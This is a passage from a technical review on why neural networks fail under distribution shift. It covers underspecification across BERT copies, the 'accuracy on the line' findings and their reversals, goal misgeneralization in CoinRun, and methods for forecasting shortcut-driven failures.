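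D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the best rule for the training data uses a shortcut. Structural failure is the specification gap, and it should give every well-trained copy of a network much the same defect. Underspecification can make copies differ even if the intended solution is among the best rules.

They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

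β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. If β is 1.3 per day and D is one day, the rate is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if β is 0.4 and D is ten days. Early case counts cannot tell these two epidemics apart, but at the peak about 3 per cent of the population is infected in one and 40 per cent in the other. A program that fits the early data will settle on one pair of values or another depending on where its search starts.

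In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen looked for the same effect in language models. They trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier added on top. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new MultiNLI examples, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average.

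On HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, the copies were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories. In the sixth, where general word overlap gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. For sentences with the subject and object swapped, it ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

The intended solution and the training-ideal rule were the same for every copy, so neither could have predicted these differences. Later work suggests that the copies had learned distinct solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the copies by their scores on the word-overlap examples gives essentially the same groups as sorting them by the low-error region of the weight landscape they ended up in.

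Developers often train several copies and keep the one with the best score, but this may not help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The copies that scored in the top 15 per cent on one familiar test set were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on a second. A slightly higher score is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar examples if it predicts so little about performance on other familiar ones. The scores of a larger BERT were more consistent between the two sets.

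D'Amour and colleagues found differences between copies in several other fields. They trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are, then measured whether the models associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although they were about equally good at the task. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease also varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

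Their results for ordinary object recognition are less dramatic. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average was 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. This spread was much wider, but still small compared with the 56-point fall the copies shared. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, the average was 25.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Testing one copy on ObjectNet would therefore have shown almost exactly how accurate the others would be, though not which images each would get wrong.

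### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy on familiar data can predict accuracy on unfamiliar data very well when networks differ more widely in accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar data. On many pairs of datasets, the models that were more accurate on the familiar data were also more accurate on the unfamiliar data, and plotting one accuracy against the other gave nearly a straight line.

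The line appears after Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. This conversion stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The table gives R² for the fitted lines, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Familiar data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New images collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
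| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst-performing region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, networks that differed in size, training time or number of training images fell at different points on the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data. The new data were harder, so accuracy on familiar data usually overstated accuracy on new data by a predictable amount.

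Miller and colleagues explain how such a line could arise with a simple model of two classes. Examples of the classes have averages μ and −μ, with normally distributed noise of size σ. The new conditions change μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy).

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an accuracy of 90 per cent under familiar conditions falls to 81.5 per cent under new ones, 95 falls to 87.5, and 99 falls to 94.8. The random change Δ has little effect because, when the inputs have many dimensions, it is almost at right angles to any direction the classifier uses.

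The theorem gives no reason to expect a line when a shortcut reverses, because the reversal alters the inputs in a direction that the classifiers use. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an adversary who knows the classifiers and chooses Δ to lower their accuracy.

This helps to reconcile the line with the results for BERT. HANS targets particular shortcuts, whereas most of Miller and colleagues' new data came from ordinary changes of source, time or place. The range of accuracy on familiar data also matters, because a line fitted to models that score anywhere from 30 to 95 per cent can have a high R² even if models with nearly equal scores rank differently on the new data.

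The line also has practical limits as a forecast. To find its slope, researchers normally have to test other models on labelled data from the new conditions, although they can sometimes estimate it from how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled data. The line also predicts only average accuracy. A hospital could use it to predict that a network will be right 88 per cent of the time, but not that most of the errors will involve one kind of patient.

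### Where the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the line. One was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals in which the task is to detect tumours. Networks that were 95 per cent accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent at a new one, where guessing would give 50. The line also fitted poorly for CIFAR-10 images with random noise spread evenly in all directions (R² of 0.44). It fitted much better when the noise varied in the same directions as the images (R² of 0.93), as an extension of their theory predicts.

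Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that the relationship between accuracy under familiar conditions and accuracy under new ones can reverse. They repeatedly retrained the last layer of each of ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly all the networks, the versions that were more accurate at familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one.

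These differences in accuracy on familiar data were very small. The reversal became obvious only when Teney and colleagues added a penalty that pushed different copies of the last layer to rely on different features, which produced a wider range of models. But they also used common training methods without the penalty on five other datasets, and found reversals to varying extents on four of them. On Waterbirds, stopping training when accuracy on familiar data was highest did not give the best accuracy on the new data.

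Earlier studies could easily have missed this reversal. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and combined all ten networks in one graph. The points then formed a vertical line, because the models had similar accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy at the new hospital.

| Pattern across models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
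| Familiar and new accuracy rise together | The change in conditions is mild |
| Familiar accuracy is similar, new accuracy varies | Several rules fit the training data equally well |
| New accuracy is low for every model | The change is too severe for what the models learned |
| New accuracy falls as familiar accuracy rises | A feature that helps on familiar data misleads on new data |

A positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can also hide a negative correlation within part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of images in which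 the correlation was as low as possible, and found one of 55,000 images in which it was −0.60.

Most of the images can go against the overall trend because a correlation shows the direction of a change and not its size. Suppose one model is 2 points less accurate than another on 77 per cent of the images and 15 points more accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then about 2 points higher.

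Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and checked the result on others, so the reversal is not just due to the models used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The size of the subset varied greatly between datasets. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 6 per cent of the new images.

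The method finds images on which better models do worse, but does not identify the feature responsible. In the camera-trap images from Terra Incognita, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones tended to resemble the training images, with the animal centred in daylight. This fits shortcut learning. For the X-rays, another possibility is that the fifth collection labelled some conditions differently, so a model that had learned the original labels better would appear to make more mistakes.

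Models that are more accurate under familiar conditions are usually more accurate under new ones too. Some researchers take this correlation as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that it shows a weakness in the tests. They derive conditions under which a change of distribution can reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut, and prove that a strong positive correlation should not appear under those conditions. Most standard tests do show a strong positive correlation, so a model can do well on them while relying on a shortcut that would fail elsewhere.

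Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a network that detects collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the network relied on the tube. Testing it at another hospital where treated patients also have tubes would not reveal this. The network would fail on undiagnosed patients, who are the ones who need it.

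Whether the line holds therefore depends partly on the kind of change. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates diversity shift, in which the new data contain features that were absent from the old, from correlation shift, in which the same features occur but relate differently to the labels. Correlation shift gives the clearest reason to expect a reversal, because the models that gained the most accuracy from a feature can lose the most when its relation to the labels changes. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in the training labels, combined with many irrelevant features, can also make the correlation between accuracy on the old and new data negative.

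### Skill aimed at the wrong feature

A network can score low in new conditions because it has lost its ability, or because it still has the ability but applies it to the wrong feature. ResNet-50's errors on heavily pixelated photographs look like a loss of ability. When it labels a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, it correctly recognises the texture, but people wanted it to recognise the shape.

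Langosco, Koch and colleagues give a clearer example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The network was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level.

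When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the character still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Further tests suggested that it was moving right rather than, for example, heading for the wall at the end. The coin had a little influence, because the character missed it slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

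Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a sequence of actions τ. One is that τ came from an agent that optimises some reward, and the other is that it came from a "device" whose actions do not optimise anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new conditions is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

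The probabilities depend on which rewards and devices the analyst considers plausible beforehand. Langosco and colleagues calculated them only for a simple grid world, so the evidence for CoinRun is that the character clearly played well but went to the wrong place.

Someone who assumed that the network had learned the intended solution would have correctly predicted that it could still avoid obstacles, but not where the character would go. The training-ideal rule did not settle this, because going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, and the network missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that a network could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins only in the rightmost fifth.

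A small amount of variety in training does not always remove a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, going to the corner was no longer the best rule, but the network still partly relied on it until the region was quite large. An analyst who knew only the best rule for those mazes would have expected the network to stop relying on the corner when the region was smaller.

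In another maze, the network learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Neither choice is clearly a mistake unless someone has specified whether colour or shape should matter.

A fall in accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of failure. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on systems that detect fake speech, points out that a change of conditions can worsen the performance of almost any model, including one that learned the right features. To diagnose a shortcut, researchers have to change the suspected cue while keeping the relevant content the same, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

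### Forecasting failures from measured features

Experiments like these can also provide numerical forecasts. Let h be a model's prediction from a core feature c and a shortcut feature s, and let h̄ be the average of h over the values of s that occur with a given c in deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* shows that if s adds no information about the label in deployment, the average squared error is

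E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The last term is the error due to relying on the shortcut. Researchers can estimate it without labels by varying s and recording how much the predictions change. If changes in s move each prediction 0.3 above or below its average, the shortcut adds 0.09 to the squared error. The formula does not predict the other term, which is how well the rest of the model will work. It also fails if the shortcut reverses, because s then still contains information about the label.

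Some methods use data that developers already have to look for reliance on a shortcut. *UNMASK* takes training examples in which a cue is present but the label contradicts it, and checks whether the model gives the answer that the cue suggests more often than when the cue is absent. MultiNLI contains a few hundred such examples for word overlap. The check cannot be used on the original CoinRun levels, which contain no such examples because the coin was always at the end. Where it can be used, it shows that a cue may be influencing the model, but not how much accuracy the model would lose without the cue.

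*From Training to Deployment* (2026) measures how sensitive a model is to each feature in several environments, on the principle that sensitivity to a core feature should stay constant while sensitivity to a shortcut varies. The method identifies shortcuts exactly in a linear setting where the average values of the shortcut features change between environments and those of the core features do not. An analyst has to know that the environments differ in this way before trusting the result.

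Marty and colleagues have made the most precise forecasts so far, predicting almost exactly when networks would switch from one feature to another. But they worked with images of digits and had added the colours and watermarks themselves.

Other researchers look inside trained networks. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks in which several rules give perfect accuracy on familiar data but different answers on new data. Using only familiar data, they recorded each network's attention patterns, which show how strongly it draws on each part of the input. From these patterns they could predict which rule each network would follow on new data.

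The patterns did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers disabled some of them, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. A forecast can therefore be right even if the explanation behind it is wrong. But a pattern that predicts behaviour across hundreds of similar networks may predict different behaviour in a network with a different design.

For language models, internal features that affect the answer seem to be a better guide. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) first identifies the mechanisms a model uses to solve a task correctly on familiar inputs, then checks whether the model uses the same mechanisms on a new input. Across five tasks, features with a causal role were better than features without one at predicting whether answers would be correct, especially in new conditions.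 This method needs the new input but not the correct answer, so it can warn a user about a particular answer but can't show a developer beforehand which kinds of input will cause errors. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) likewise looks for signs of an error while an image classifier is running.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should judge explanations of a network by the failures they predict. In its example, a translation model may be choosing gender by using a person's gender directly or by using their profession as a substitute. Both explanations can fit the same repeated measurements, but they predict different translations when someone's gender is unusual for their profession.

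*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls accurate prediction of behaviour in new situations difficult and "arguably impossible" without understanding a model's internals. This claim is too strong for average accuracy, which Miller and colleagues predicted well on many datasets without looking inside any model, but it is more plausible for rare or selective failures. The same paper expresses the hope that researchers will eventually show that a model contains no mechanism that would produce a given kind of bad behaviour. Finding one shortcut is far from enough to show this. For instance, an analyst who had measured only how the COVID-19 networks responded to markers could still have been surprised by their response to an X-ray with the shoulders in an unusual place.
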